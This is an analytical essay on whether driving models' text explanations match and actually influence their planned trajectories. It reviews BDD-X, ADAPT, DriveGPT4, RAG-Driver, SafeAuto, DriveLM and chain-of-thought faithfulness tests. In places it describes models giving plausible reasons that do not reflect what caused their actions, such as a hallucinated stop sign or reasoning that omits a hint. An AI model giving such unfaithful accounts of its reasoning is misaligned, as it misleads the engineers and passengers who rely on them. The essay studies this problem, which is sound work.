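# Whether a driving model's commentary matches what the car does

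## What it means for commentary to track a driving action

Some driving systems use a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs both a planned path and text such as "slowing for the pedestrian". Engineers call this kind of network a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The planned path, or trajectory, is a list of the car's future positions at fixed time steps, usually relative to its current position. The text, or commentary, can be a description of the scene, a reason for an action, an answer to a question, or a long chain of reasoning that precedes the trajectory.

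*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 130 methods that put some form of reasoning between the camera and the driving decision. Text is still the most common form, and much of its appeal is that people can read it. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists interpretability among the clear advantages of these models, but it also lists the alignment of symbolic reasoning with continuous control among the unsolved problems. If the reasoning does not reliably match the control, it is unclear what a reader learns from the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Of the 37 papers on autonomous robots, 14 still made a central claim that depended on that text being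 a true account of the model's computation.

Commentary can track driving in three senses, and a model can satisfy some but not others. Agreement means that the stated manoeuvre matches the one in the accompanying trajectory. Dependence means that changing the meaning of the text, with the scene held fixed, changes the trajectory accordingly. Grounding means that the object or event mentioned in the text is present in the scene, and that removing it changes both the text and the trajectory.

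### One pedestrian, three tests

Consider an invented case. A car approaches a crossing at 8 m/s. The model outputs the text "stopping for the pedestrian" and a trajectory in which the speed falls steadily to 0.4 m/s over four seconds. Agreement needs nothing more than this one pair of outputs: the text names a stop, and the planned speed comes down almost to one. (Whether 0.4 m/s is a stop or a crawl depends on where somebody sets the threshold, and agreement scores inherit choices of this kind.)

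For dependence, a researcher replaces the model's text with "the road is clear", leaves the images as they were, and has the model compute the trajectory again. Suppose that the new trajectory holds 8 m/s. Two standard distances express how far apart the plans are. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between corresponding points of two trajectories, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between their last points. For trajectories w and w′ with T points each:

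ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖  and  FDE = ‖w_T − w′_T‖

With one point per second, the braking car reaches 7.05, 12.2, 15.45 and 16.8 m, and the car that holds its speed reaches 8, 16, 24 and 32 m. The ADE is therefore about 7.1 m and the FDE is 15.2 m. These measures are called "errors" because they usually compare a prediction with what an expert driver did. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines ADE that way. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two trajectories from the same model, before and after an edit. A large value then means that the plan moved a lot, but not necessarily that it got worse.

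A large shift alone does not show that the model is responding to meaning, though, because a network may react to any change in its input text. Manalu and colleagues therefore also reword the text without altering its meaning, and subtract the shift that this paraphrase control causes. If "braking for the person on foot" moves the invented trajectory by 0.3 m on average, about 6.8 m of the 7.1 m shift can be attributed to the change of meaning. If the paraphrase moves it by 7 m, almost none can. The direction of the shift also matters, and neither distance records it. A plan to brake even harder after the swap would also raise the ADE, although it contradicts the new text.

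A small effect from replacing the text is hard to interpret because the pedestrian is still in the image, and the model may use the text but give the image more weight. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *VLADriveBench* that a strong visual signal can mask a real contribution from the text in replacement tests generally. It therefore helps to run the reverse swap as well, pairing "stopping for the pedestrian" with an empty road. Dependence on the text can also be dangerous. In the invented case, the car that holds 8 m/s passes the test because it follows the text, but it is about to hit the pedestrian.

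For grounding, the researcher lets the model write its own text again, erases the pedestrian from the images, and reruns the whole model. The text should then stop mentioning the pedestrian, and the speed should stay near 8 m/s. If the new text is "continuing, the road is clear" but the speed still falls to 0.4 m/s, the text followed the change in the scene and the trajectory did not. The new text and trajectory also fail on agreement. A scene can have two reasons to stop, however. If there is a red light behind the crossing, a good driver would brake whether or not anyone was on it.

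| Property | What the researcher does | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Compares the original text and trajectory | "Stopping", and the speed falls from 8 to 0.4 m/s | "Stopping", and the speed stays at 8 m/s |
| Dependence | Swaps the text for "the road is clear", keeps the images | The speed stays near 8 m/s, while a paraphrase leaves the braking intact | The speed still falls to 0.4 m/s, or a paraphrase moves the trajectory just as far |
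| Grounding | Erases the pedestrian, runs the model afresh | The text drops the pedestrian and the speed stays near 8 m/s | The text still names a pedestrian, or the speed still falls to 0.4 m/s |

Agreement without dependence is probably the easiest combination to produce. The text and trajectory both come from the same images, so a pedestrian in view can lead to both the word "stopping" and the braking without the text affecting the braking. Erasing the pedestrian then changes both outputs, so the model passes on grounding too. A model can also have dependence without grounding, as when it outputs text about a pedestrian who is not there and the car brakes because of that text. The commentary then correctly explains the braking, even though it misdescribes the road.

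A trajectory can also depend on the commentary without agreeing with it, if it shifts whenever the text shifts but too weakly or too early to match. Nguyen and colleagues found both this pattern and its reverse, agreement without dependence, among three models. ORION, a model trained in simulation, had the highest agreement, yet its trajectory did not depend on the meaning of its text. Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model, had lower agreement, but its trajectory did respond to meaning.

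### Four ways to connect text and action

Which of these tests can be run depends on how the text and the driving are connected. In the loosest arrangement, one network drives and a separate network describes the same video. Wayve, a developer of driving software, announced LINGO-1 in 2023 as a model trained on the commentary of expert drivers and able to answer questions such as "Why did you slow down?". *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* (Wood, 2024) describes LINGO-1's output as open-loop commentary, in contrast to a successor that joined language and driving in one model. A separate commentator can agree with the driving network most of the time, much as a front-seat passenger can usually tell why the car is braking. The driving cannot depend on the text, because the driving network never receives it. When that network brakes for a bad reason, such as a shadow on the road,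 a commentator with no access to it is likely to give a more sensible reason than the actual one.

Another design writes the text after the action, from the driver's internal state. The 2018 paper that introduced BDD-X, a dataset of driving videos with written explanations, calls such text an introspective explanation, as opposed to a rationalization, which only has to justify the behaviour. Access to the internal state is an advantage because that state contains whatever produced the action. Replacing the text can't test this design, because the action comes before the text, though the text can still be accurate. A suitable test is to alter the driver's internal state and check whether the text changes with it.

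One network can also produce the text and the trajectory through separate output layers. Shared internal features push the two towards agreement, and training on text may improve the driving through those features. But the trajectory does not take the text as input, so replacing the text cannot change the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues excluded the model OmniDrive from their experiments because its planning layer does not receive the reasoning. Tang and colleagues regard rationalization as the core risk of descriptive commentary, since a text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

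Only when the text comes first, and the part of the model that computes the trajectory takes it as input, do the words have a path to the wheels. Foutter and colleagues write such a model as

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)

where o is the observation, z the text and a the action. The model first draws a text from the observation, then an action from both. It is tempting to see in this formula a promise that the action goes through the text. It contains no such promise. By the rules of probability, any joint distribution over text and action splits up in this way, including one where the text has no influence whatever and π(a | z, o) equals π(a | o). The difficulty lies in the o that remains in the first factor. The decoder receives the images along with the text, and it can compute the entire trajectory from the images. Training on recorded drives rewards a trajectory close to the human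 driver's, and nothing in that reward penalises a route around the text.

Foutter and colleagues describe a strict ideal in which the action depends only on the final step of the text, p(a | z_K). A real system built this way would lose detail about geometry and motion because, as Tang and colleagues note, language describes them only indirectly. For example, "stopping for the pedestrian" does not specify where the car should stop.

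Even when a trajectory changes with the text, the change may depend on something other than the text's meaning. The decoder may respond to the presence of text, its length, or a word that happened to accompany slow driving in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that made ORION plan a shorter path and shuffled its words into nonsense. The path still shrank by practically the same amount.

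### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that produced the output. They conclude that when a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written ones, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. This applies directly to explanations that a driving system writes after the action, even if the component that writes them has good access to the one that drives. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that an explanation that is only plausible may be the worst case, because people act on it. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical driving example in which a vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, the explanation reads "no obstacles ahead", and the engineers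 debug the wrong fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that neither human judgement of an explanation nor comparison with a human-written answer can measure faithfulness, since both measure what people expect. Reference-based text scores such as BLEU and CIDEr are therefore not evidence of faithfulness. They rate generated text by its overlap with text that people wrote for the same scene. BLEU counts matching runs of words, while CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive ones. Neither uses the trajectory, so in the invented case "stopping for the pedestrian" would earn the same score whether the speed fell to 0.4 m/s or stayed at 8 m/s. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the driving benchmarks DriveLM and LingoQA also grade language against reference answers, separately from the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues point out that adding a trajectory score does not solve the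 problem, because the commentary and the trajectory can each score well without being connected.

Agreement between commentary and action is better evidence than a text score, but it doesn't establish faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient, because a model can produce text that is consistent with the scene, itself and the action, yet compute the action without using the text. Text-first designs need testing too, since Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified. They also doubt that strict faithfulness is achievable, and call for assessing degrees of it by model, task and kind of input. This seems right for driving, where text could plausibly influence the action at a confusing junction but not on an empty road.

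### Tests borrowed from language models

Driving researchers took the practice of testing an explanation by tampering with it from work on language models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) took the reasoning that a model wrote before answering multiple-choice questions and cut it short, inserted a mistake, reworded it, or replaced it with dots. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tampered with the prompt instead. Barez and colleagues report that they arranged the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models often chose that position even when it was wrong, accuracy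 fell by as much as 36%, and the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Researchers disagree about how much this omission shows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

This method is harder to apply to driving. Researchers can count changed answers to multiple-choice questions, but almost any edit may shift a trajectory slightly, which is why the method uses distances between trajectories and a paraphrase control. Barez and colleagues also worry that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write by itself, so the output could change because the text is strange rather than because of what it means. "The road is clear", paired with an image of a pedestrian, could be such text.

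It also matters whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the model makes predictions on recorded scenes, and its output doesn't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the predictions drive the car, in a simulator or on a road, and the next image depends on what the car just did. Tang and colleagues note that errors compound this way. A small effect of the text at each step can therefore add up to a large one, but the comparison is less clean. In the invented case, the car with the false text is 0.95 m closer to the pedestrian one second after the swap than it would have been, and from then on the two runs differ in their images as well as their words.

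## BDD-X: explanations written from the controller's attention

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) wanted commentary based on the driving network's own processing rather than an outside observer's view. They trained a controller on dashcam video, then trained a text generator whose explanations had to draw on the same parts of the image as the controller's decisions. They argue that a mere rationalization can help passengers accept a self-driving car but does less to help anyone understand what causes its behaviour. To train the generator, they collected the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X) dataset, which researchers were still using in 2026.

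### Reasons from an observer

BDD-X contains 6,984 dashcam videos of human drivers, or about 77 hours of driving. A typical video lasts 40 seconds and shows three or four actions, for a total of over 26,000 actions. Kim and colleagues recruited annotators who knew US driving rules through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The annotators imagined themselves as driving instructors. For each action, they marked the start and end, described what the driver was doing ("The car is moving into the left lane"), and separately explained why ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). The recordings also include the car's speed, course and position.

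The annotators had not driven the cars and had no access to the drivers' thoughts. Kim and colleagues call the annotations post-hoc rationalizations, and they point out that nobody can obtain a human account of what a neural controller was "thinking". A model that learns to explain itself from BDD-X is therefore two steps away from the right kind of example, because the text is an observer's inference about a human driver and the model has to use it to explain a network.

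The justifications are also fairly uniform. "Traffic" occurs 7,486 times and "light" 6,116 times, compared with 649 times for "pedestrian", counting all forms of each word.

### One attention map or two

The controller takes the four latest video frames, the car's current motion and some navigational information. A convolutional network turns the frames into a grid of 12 by 20 regions, each of which it describes with a vector xᵢ of 64 numbers. Spatial attention then gives each region a weight αᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the controller works from the weighted sum

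y = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ

so a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. From this sum, and a memory of earlier moments, the controller predicts an acceleration and a change of course. An extra term in the training loss penalises spread-out attention. Its strength, λ_c, determines how strongly the map concentrates on a few regions.

Kim and colleagues trained the controller, then froze it and trained the text generator. The generator receives the predicted acceleration and change of course together with image features, and writes a description followed by an explanation. The survey *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes aligning the two networks' attention as a way to create a dependency between controller and explanation. This dependency runs only from the controller to the text.

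In the version with strongly aligned attention, there is a single map. The generator takes the controller's weighted sum as its visual input, so it has no other view of the scene. With weakly aligned attention, the generator has a map of its own, and training penalises the distance between the two maps:

L_a = λ_a Σₜ Σᵢ αᶜₜ,ᵢ (log αᶜₜ,ᵢ − log αʲₜ,ᵢ)

Here αᶜ is the controller's map, αʲ is the generator's, t runs over time steps and i over regions. The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the maps are identical. Because each term is multiplied by the controller's weight, the penalty is largest when the generator neglects a region the controller relied on. Suppose there are two regions, a traffic light and everything else, and the controller gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence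 is 0.37 if the generator splits its attention evenly and 1.76 if it reverses the weights.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues built a rationalization baseline with its own attention map and no penalty for differing from the controller's. The baseline still receives the controller's decision, as the predicted acceleration and course, but nothing makes it use the image regions behind that decision.

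Even a perfectly shared attention map leaves out speed, course and navigation, which enter the controller separately from the image. If the controller turns right because of the navigational input, the map can't show that. These inputs seem to matter a good deal. An attention-based controller given one frame and none of these inputs had a mean acceleration error of 6.87 m/s², compared with 2.29 m/s² when it had four frames and the extra inputs.

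Kim and colleagues also concede that some regions with high attention weights may have no causal effect on the output. Two of them had earlier developed a filter that discards such regions, and it removed about 60% of the strongly attended pixels. Kim and colleagues left its use here to future work, so the generator learned to match an unfiltered attention map.

### Scores for aligned and unaligned explanations

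The main automatic score was CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written text. The table gives the scores for the explanations, excluding the descriptions that precede them, and the share of explanations that human judges accepted.

| Version | Concentration of controller's map (λ_c) | CIDEr-D | Accepted by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization baseline | 0 | 61.99 | 64.0% |
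| Strongly aligned | 0 | 62.24 | not rated |
| Strongly aligned | 100 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Weakly aligned | 0 | 64.19 | not rated |
| Weakly aligned | 100 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

The best weakly aligned model beats the baseline by 7.5 points, but the two differ in more than alignment. The best model uses a controller with concentrated attention, while the baseline uses one whose attention was not constrained in training. With λ_c at 0 throughout, weak alignment adds 2.2 points and strong alignment adds 0.25. Kim and colleagues report no baseline with λ_c at 100, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gain concentrated attention would have produced without alignment. They also report only one score per configuration, with no spread over repeated training runs.

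Concentrating the attention map also made the driving slightly less accurate. The controller's mean acceleration error rose from 2.29 m/s² at λ_c = 0 to 2.68 m/s² at λ_c = 100, and the controller with the best-scoring explanations was not the one that drove best.

The human ratings come from 250 randomly chosen clips. Three judges rated each explanation from 1 (correct and specific) to 4 (major error), and an explanation passed if at least two of them gave it a 1 or a 2. The percentages in the table correspond to 160 clips for the baseline, 156 for strong alignment and 165 for weak alignment, so the weakly aligned model beat the baseline by five clips.

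Is that more than chance? For two independent samples of 250 clips, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.64 × 0.36/250 + 0.66 × 0.34/250) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. A 95% interval around the observed 2 points then runs from about −6 to +10. The samples weren't independent, however, because the models explained the same clips, and a paired comparison can detect smaller differences. It ignores every clip on which both models passed or both failed, and asks whether the remaining clips split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The most favourable possibility is that the models differed on exactly five clips and that the weakly aligned model won all five. Five tosses all land the same way with a probability of 2/32, or about 0.06, which still misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. Any other split that leaves a lead of five clips is weaker evidence than this.

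So the ratings are not good evidence that alignment improved the explanations. By the same reasoning, the strongly aligned model's four-clip deficit is not evidence that a shared map made them worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where something important could have been, such as a possible stop sign, and that this may confuse the generator. That may well happen, but a difference of four clips doesn't need a special explanation.

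### What a match with human text measures

Even if all the gains had been large and certain, they would still have been gains in how closely the explanations resembled an observer's account of a human driver.

In a hypothetical clip, the driver stops at a red light, and the annotator writes "the car stops because the light is red". The controller, given the same frames, predicts a mild acceleration because most of its attention is on the empty lane ahead. A faithful commentary would be "the car accelerates because the lane is clear". This sentence would get a low score because it shares little with the annotator's, and a judge who watched the video would mark it as wrong. If the model produced the annotator's sentence instead, it would get a nearly perfect score, although the sentence is false about the controller. Tuning the system on these scores would make it less likely to produce the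 faithful sentence.

This matters because the controller and the driver probably did noticeably different things at many moments, and the reference text explains only the driver. With the best-scoring explanations, the controller's mean acceleration error was 2.68 m/s², more than the 1.9 m/s² at which the car brakes in the invented crossing example. Part of the error may be noise, since Kim and colleagues derived the reference acceleration from changes in measured speed.

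Kim and colleagues partly answer this. They argue that the visible scene usually reveals typical causes of human driving, and they see it as a good sign that explanations became more like people's when the generator had to follow the controller's attention. I think a weaker version of their argument holds. If this alignment caused the gain at all, the controller's attention probably covers the objects that people cite. That would be worth knowing, but it would not establish that any given sentence reports what caused the controller's action. They describe the improvement as one of "plausibility", which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish from faithfulness.

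Another weakness of the scores is that a justification written for a different video can still score fairly well. To check their annotators, Kim and colleagues had two people independently annotate each of 998 training videos. In 165 clips, both people wrote the same description of the action, such as "the car slows down", and their justifications scored 200.72 CIDEr against each other. A justification from a different video with the same action description scored 136.72. The 64-point gap is evidence that the annotators were responding to the particular scene. But the justification from the other video, which may be false of the clip, still scored about two thirds as high.

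Cars that slow down mostly do so for a small number of reasons, so a text generator can score well by naming the usual reason for the action. Every version of the 2018 model, including the baseline, receives the controller's predicted action as an input and can exploit this. (The 136.72 is not directly comparable with the models' scores in the 60s, because it comes from a selected set of clips with common, stereotyped actions.)

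The controller predicts an acceleration at every time step, so a researcher could average these predictions over a clip and check whether they match words like "slows" or "accelerates" in the text. To test whether the text depends on the controller, a researcher could give the generator a false acceleration, or hide the most heavily weighted region from the controller, and see what changes. Kim and colleagues report neither kind of test.

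### ADAPT: two outputs from shared features

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ADAPT*, objected that the 2018 generator had to work with image features that another task had already fixed. Their model learns both tasks at once. One video encoder processes 32 frames, and two separate networks, or heads, use its features. The text head writes a narration of the action and a reason, while the control head predicts signals such as speed and course. The training loss is simply the sum of the two tasks' losses:

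L = L_control + L_text

Both losses shape the shared encoder. After training, either head can run without the other, and the text head doesn't receive the predicted controls. In that respect, ADAPT connects its outputs more loosely than the 2018 model did. Jin and colleagues explicitly assume that the two tasks align in the shared representation, but they don't measure whether the narration matches the predicted speed or course.

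Joint training did help. Without the control head, the CIDEr score for reasons was 89.7 instead of 102.6. Without the text head, the speed error was 3.4 m/s instead of 2.5, although the course error was practically the same. These results are decent evidence that the two tasks share useful features. They don't show whether the heads agree on any particular clip, because both can improve on average while making mistakes on different clips.

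The human evaluation has the same gap. Jin and colleagues report that judges found 90.3% of ADAPT's reasons correct, and they compare this with the 66.0% for weakly aligned attention. But the 2018 judges saw a reason with no description of the action, while ADAPT's judges saw it next to the annotator's correct description. ADAPT's judges were therefore rating its reason as an explanation of what the human driver did, and their rating would not have shown whether ADAPT itself had narrated or predicted some other action. In a separate round, the judges saw ADAPT's own narration and reason together, and the figure was 82.7%. None of the three rounds used the predicted controls.

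### DriveGPT4: words and controls from one decoder

In *DriveGPT4*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed the separate heads. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2, a general language model, to answer questions about a driving video and to give control outputs as text, such as the digits of the next speed. In their printed example, the model states its action and its reason before it is asked for the speed and turning angle in the same conversation. It can then use its stated action as context for the speed, so its words could affect the control output. This was not possible in the 2018 model or ADAPT.

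Xu and colleagues removed BDD-X samples in which the recorded control signals contradicted the human text. They report 2,123 clips in the original test set, and the three difficulty levels of their own test set add up to 1,809. If the filter accounts for the whole difference, it discarded about 15% of the clips. They apparently had some way to recognise these contradictions, but they do not report applying it to the model's own answers.

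Their printed example also shows why the check is difficult. The car is moving at 2.15 m/s. The model's answers are that the car "slows down to a stop", that the light ahead became red, and that the next speed will be 2.09 m/s. The predicted speed is lower, so the answers agree in direction, but a single speed for the next time step can't show whether the car will stop or keep rolling slowly. The predicted drop is also just 0.06 m/s, and the model's typical speed error (root mean square) on the test set is 1.30 m/s, over twenty times as large.

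ChatGPT wrote 40,000 of the 56,000 driving-related training samples without seeing the videos. It worked from the human captions, the recorded speeds and turning angles, and the positions of detected objects. In one sample it wrote that the drivers make sure the road is clear before they accelerate, although its inputs didn't show what the driver had checked. Adding ChatGPT's conversations to the training data still lowered the speed error from 1.69 to 1.30 m/s, so training on text can evidently improve driving even when the text is partly invented.

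### RAG-Driver: reasons retrieved from similar drives

*RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the single decoder and adds retrieved examples to the prompt. For each new clip, the system finds two similar clips in the BDD-X training set and includes them with their human-written actions and reasons. The prompt also lists the car's last seven speeds, accelerations, curvatures and courses. The model then writes the action, the reason, and the next speed and course, in that order.

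Yuan and colleagues write that the alignment of text with control signals in these examples enables "faithful introspective explanation". Their experiments do not test this, because they compare the model's text with human text and its controls with the recorded ones, but never the text with the controls. "Introspective" also means much less here than it did in 2018, because the text now comes before the control prediction and part of its content comes from other people's accounts of other drives.

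One of their own experiments suggests that the text score and the control output are only loosely connected. Adding retrieved examples helped control somewhat, reducing the course error from 5.61 to 4.48 degrees. But the CIDEr score for the reasons nearly doubled, from 58.9 to 109.1, while the speed error barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.69 m/s. This would be hard to explain if the score measured how well the text accounts for the model's choice of speed.

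A more mundane explanation is that retrieval supplies suitable phrases. Yuan and colleagues trained the retriever to treat clips as similar when their human-written descriptions and reasons used similar words. In their sample prompt, the retrieved clip's action and reason match the expected answer word for word. This resembles the 2018 check in which a justification from a different video scored 136.72.

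Wording may also explain part of the low score outside the United States. On 58 question-answer pairs from London, with narration by a professional driving instructor, the CIDEr score for reasons was only 17.1. The model's reasons may have been much worse there, or a London instructor may word things differently from Mechanical Turk annotators, and CIDEr doesn't distinguish between the two.

Yuan and colleagues also report a clip in which the model attributed the car's slowing to a stop sign that did not exist. They suspect that the small model had learned a spurious correlation from limited data. The paper does not test whether the imaginary sign affected the predicted speed or only the text. Because the model predicts the speed after writing the text, a researcher could delete the sign from the stated reason and have the model predict the speed again.

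### BDD-X in 2025 and 2026

*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the parts an agreement test would need. Its model again produces an action, a reason and then the control values, and the system checks the stated action against traffic rules. One rule is that a stop sign implies stopping or decelerating. For BDD-X, the system uses 35 rules, each with a learned weight. It combines them with the detected objects, the car's recent motion and the stated action to find the most probable correct action. If this contradicts the stated action, the system overrides the stated action and prompts the model again.

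Each override changes the text that precedes the control prediction, so it resembles a text replacement test in normal operation. Zhang and colleagues do not include among their main results whether the predicted speed then follows the corrected action. They use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the free-text actions into 16 classes, but they compare the classes with the annotators' text. Scoring agreement between the model's text and its control output would also require sorting the control output into the same classes, and a single next-step speed is a poor basis for that.

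Zhang and colleagues list the published results of all four later systems together:

| System | Connection between text and control | CIDEr for reasons | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT (2023) | Shared encoder, separate heads | 102.6 | 2.68 |
| DriveGPT4 (2023) | One decoder, control after text | 102.7 | 1.09 |
| RAG-Driver (2024) | One decoder with retrieved examples, control after text | 109.1 | 0.69 |
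| SafeAuto (2025) | As RAG-Driver, with a rule check on the stated action | 96.0 | 0.65 |

Some of these values differ from those in the original papers, perhaps because DriveGPT4's developers filtered their test data. Over two years the speed error fell by about three quarters, but ADAPT predicts speed from video, whereas the later systems have the current speed or several past speeds in the prompt, and the next speed is easy to guess from the last few. The score for reasons barely changed, and the system with the best speed predictions has the lowest score for reasons. Neither column measures whether a system's reason has anything to do with its speed, so the results don't show that the reasons became less faithful or that they guided the control better.

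Other recent work also uses BDD-X. *X-Blocks* (2026) treats it as a collection of language, with 16,392 explanations averaging 13.8 words, and merges the descriptions with the justifications. It says the annotations link driving actions to "their underlying rationale", a stronger claim than the people who collected them made. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) uses the distribution of car actions in BDD-X to illustrate the limitations of existing benchmarks. That distribution is considerably imbalanced. Xu and colleagues classed 1,202 of their 1,809 test clips as easy, a group that includes cars standing still or driving straight ahead. The imbalance would also be a problem for an agreement score, since a model that always described and planned steady driving would agree with itself on every clip.

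No known BDD-X study from 2025 or 2026 scores a model's text against its own control output, although one may exist. Manalu and colleagues describe a similar gap in driving evaluations generally.

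## DriveLM: answering questions on the way to a trajectory

A BDD-X explanation gives one action and its reason in a sentence. In *DriveLM*, Sima, Renz and colleagues (2023) replaced that sentence with a series of questions that a model answers before it plans. They based the order on human drivers, who pick out the important objects, estimate what those objects will do, and then choose an action. The model produces the trajectory last, so the answers can influence it.

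The questions form a directed graph. Each node is a question with its answer, and an arrow from one node to another means the first answer should inform the second. Perception questions cover what is in the scene, prediction questions cover what the objects will do next, and planning questions cover which actions are safe. The answer to a behaviour question is then a short decision, and the answer to a motion question is the trajectory.

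One part of the dataset, DriveLM-nuScenes, has 4,871 frames of real driving with about 91 question-answer pairs each, and people wrote most of the answers. For the other part, a program generated 1.6 million pairs in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driver in CARLA is also a program, and the labels draw on the rules that triggered its actions, so they can record the real cause of a manoeuvre, which a BDD-X annotator could only infer. But that is the cause of the program's driving, not of the driving of any model later trained on the labels, as SimLingo was.

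### One scene through the graph

Sima and colleagues built a baseline, DriveLM-Agent, from BLIP-2, a general vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. One example in the paper shows a street with a construction vehicle and traffic cones ahead. The model lists the objects in front of the car and answers that the construction vehicle is parked. When asked for safe actions, it gives gentle braking, turning right and turning left. It describes the car's behaviour as going straight and driving slowly. The trajectory has points 2.5, 5.2 and 8.4 m ahead, with almost no sideways movement.

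The stated behaviour and the trajectory agree, but neither matches the planning answer. The model's list of safe actions does not include going straight at low speed, and the distance between successive trajectory points grows from 2.5 to 3.2 m, so the car speeds up slightly. Sima and colleagues describe the planning answers here as an exception to the model's generally intuitive output.

The model's earlier questions and answers are pasted into the next prompt after the word "Context:". This context contains the true answers during training but the model's own answers in use, so an early mistake can carry forward, and the model was not trained to handle one. The behaviour question can receive all the earlier answers. The motion stage, which has its own fine-tuned weights, receives only the image and the stated behaviour. An answer such as "the construction vehicle is parked" can therefore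 affect the trajectory only through the behaviour statement.

That statement carries little information. It combines one of five speed levels with one of five steering levels, and Sima and colleagues derive the correct levels from the average step of the recorded trajectory. For N steps along one axis, the average is

(1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) = (x_N − x₀)/N

The speed label depends only on where the car ends up, because the intermediate points cancel. A car that brakes evenly from 6 m/s to a stop in three seconds covers 9 m, and a car that accelerates evenly from rest to 6 m/s in the same time also covers 9 m, so both get the same label. Even a correct behaviour statement therefore doesn't specify whether the car should brake or accelerate, and the motion stage's only other input is a single still image.

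### A correct answer and a wrong plan

Sima and colleagues score each stage separately. They use SPICE and a GPT Score for the perception, prediction and planning answers. SPICE compares the objects and relations in an answer with those in a reference answer. For the GPT Score, ChatGPT rates the answer against the reference from 0 to 100. The GPT Score is lenient. BLIP-2 with no driving training scored 43 on DriveLM-nuScenes, although only about 1% of its answers met the SPICE threshold for being correct. They score the behaviour statement by accuracy, and the trajectory by distance errors and collision rate.

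Suppose a car approaches a red light at 6 m/s. The human driver brakes evenly and has travelled 5, 8 and 9 m after one, two and three seconds. The model answers that the light is red and that braking is safe, and gives the correct behaviour, "going straight, driving slowly". But its trajectory accelerates through the light, reaching 6.5, 14 and 22.5 m at the same times. The text answers all get full marks. The trajectory has an ADE of 7 m and an FDE of 13.5 m, and if the junction is empty, the collision rate doesn't change. The scores show that the model recognises traffic lights well and plans poorly, but none of them measures whether its plan contradicts its answers.

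As on BDD-X, a model can lose marks for text that fits its own driving. A second model that answered "the light is green" and produced the same trajectory would rank below the first, even though a passenger could at least tell from its answers that the car was about to drive on.

The dataset already contains most of what an agreement score would need. The rule that assigns a behaviour label to a recorded trajectory could also label the model's own trajectory, and that label could be compared with the behaviour the model stated. In the invented case, 22.5 m in three seconds would probably fall into a faster category than 9 m. Sima and colleagues do not report this comparison.

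### Whether the answers improve the plan

DriveLM does report how planning changes when the model has more or fewer answers to work from. The nuScenes columns below cover scenes like those in training, and the Waymo columns cover another company's recordings, which the model was not trained on.

| Version | Behaviour accuracy, nuScenes | ADE, nuScenes (m) | Behaviour accuracy, Waymo | ADE, Waymo (m) |
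|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory straight from the image | – | 2.63 | – | 2.78 |
| Behaviour first, no earlier answers | 61.5% | 1.39 | 35.7% | 2.76 |
| Behaviour after planning answers only | 50.4% | 2.07 | 34.6% | 2.85 |
| Behaviour after all earlier answers | 57.5% | 1.74 | 39.7% | 2.63 |

On nuScenes, having the model state a behaviour first nearly halved the trajectory error, but adding the answers meant to inform that behaviour made both the behaviour and the trajectory less accurate. On Waymo, the full set of answers helped, mainly with speed, but reduced the trajectory error by only 0.13 m. Even supplying the true behaviour reduced the error only to 2.41 m, about 13% below the version with no text.

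Sima and colleagues attribute the performance gain to the prediction and planning questions. In the experiment behind this claim, accuracy on nuScenes rose from 53.9% with perception answers alone to 58.8% with one prediction question added, but the version with no answers reached 61.5%. They concede in an appendix that better answers had little effect on behaviour and motion.

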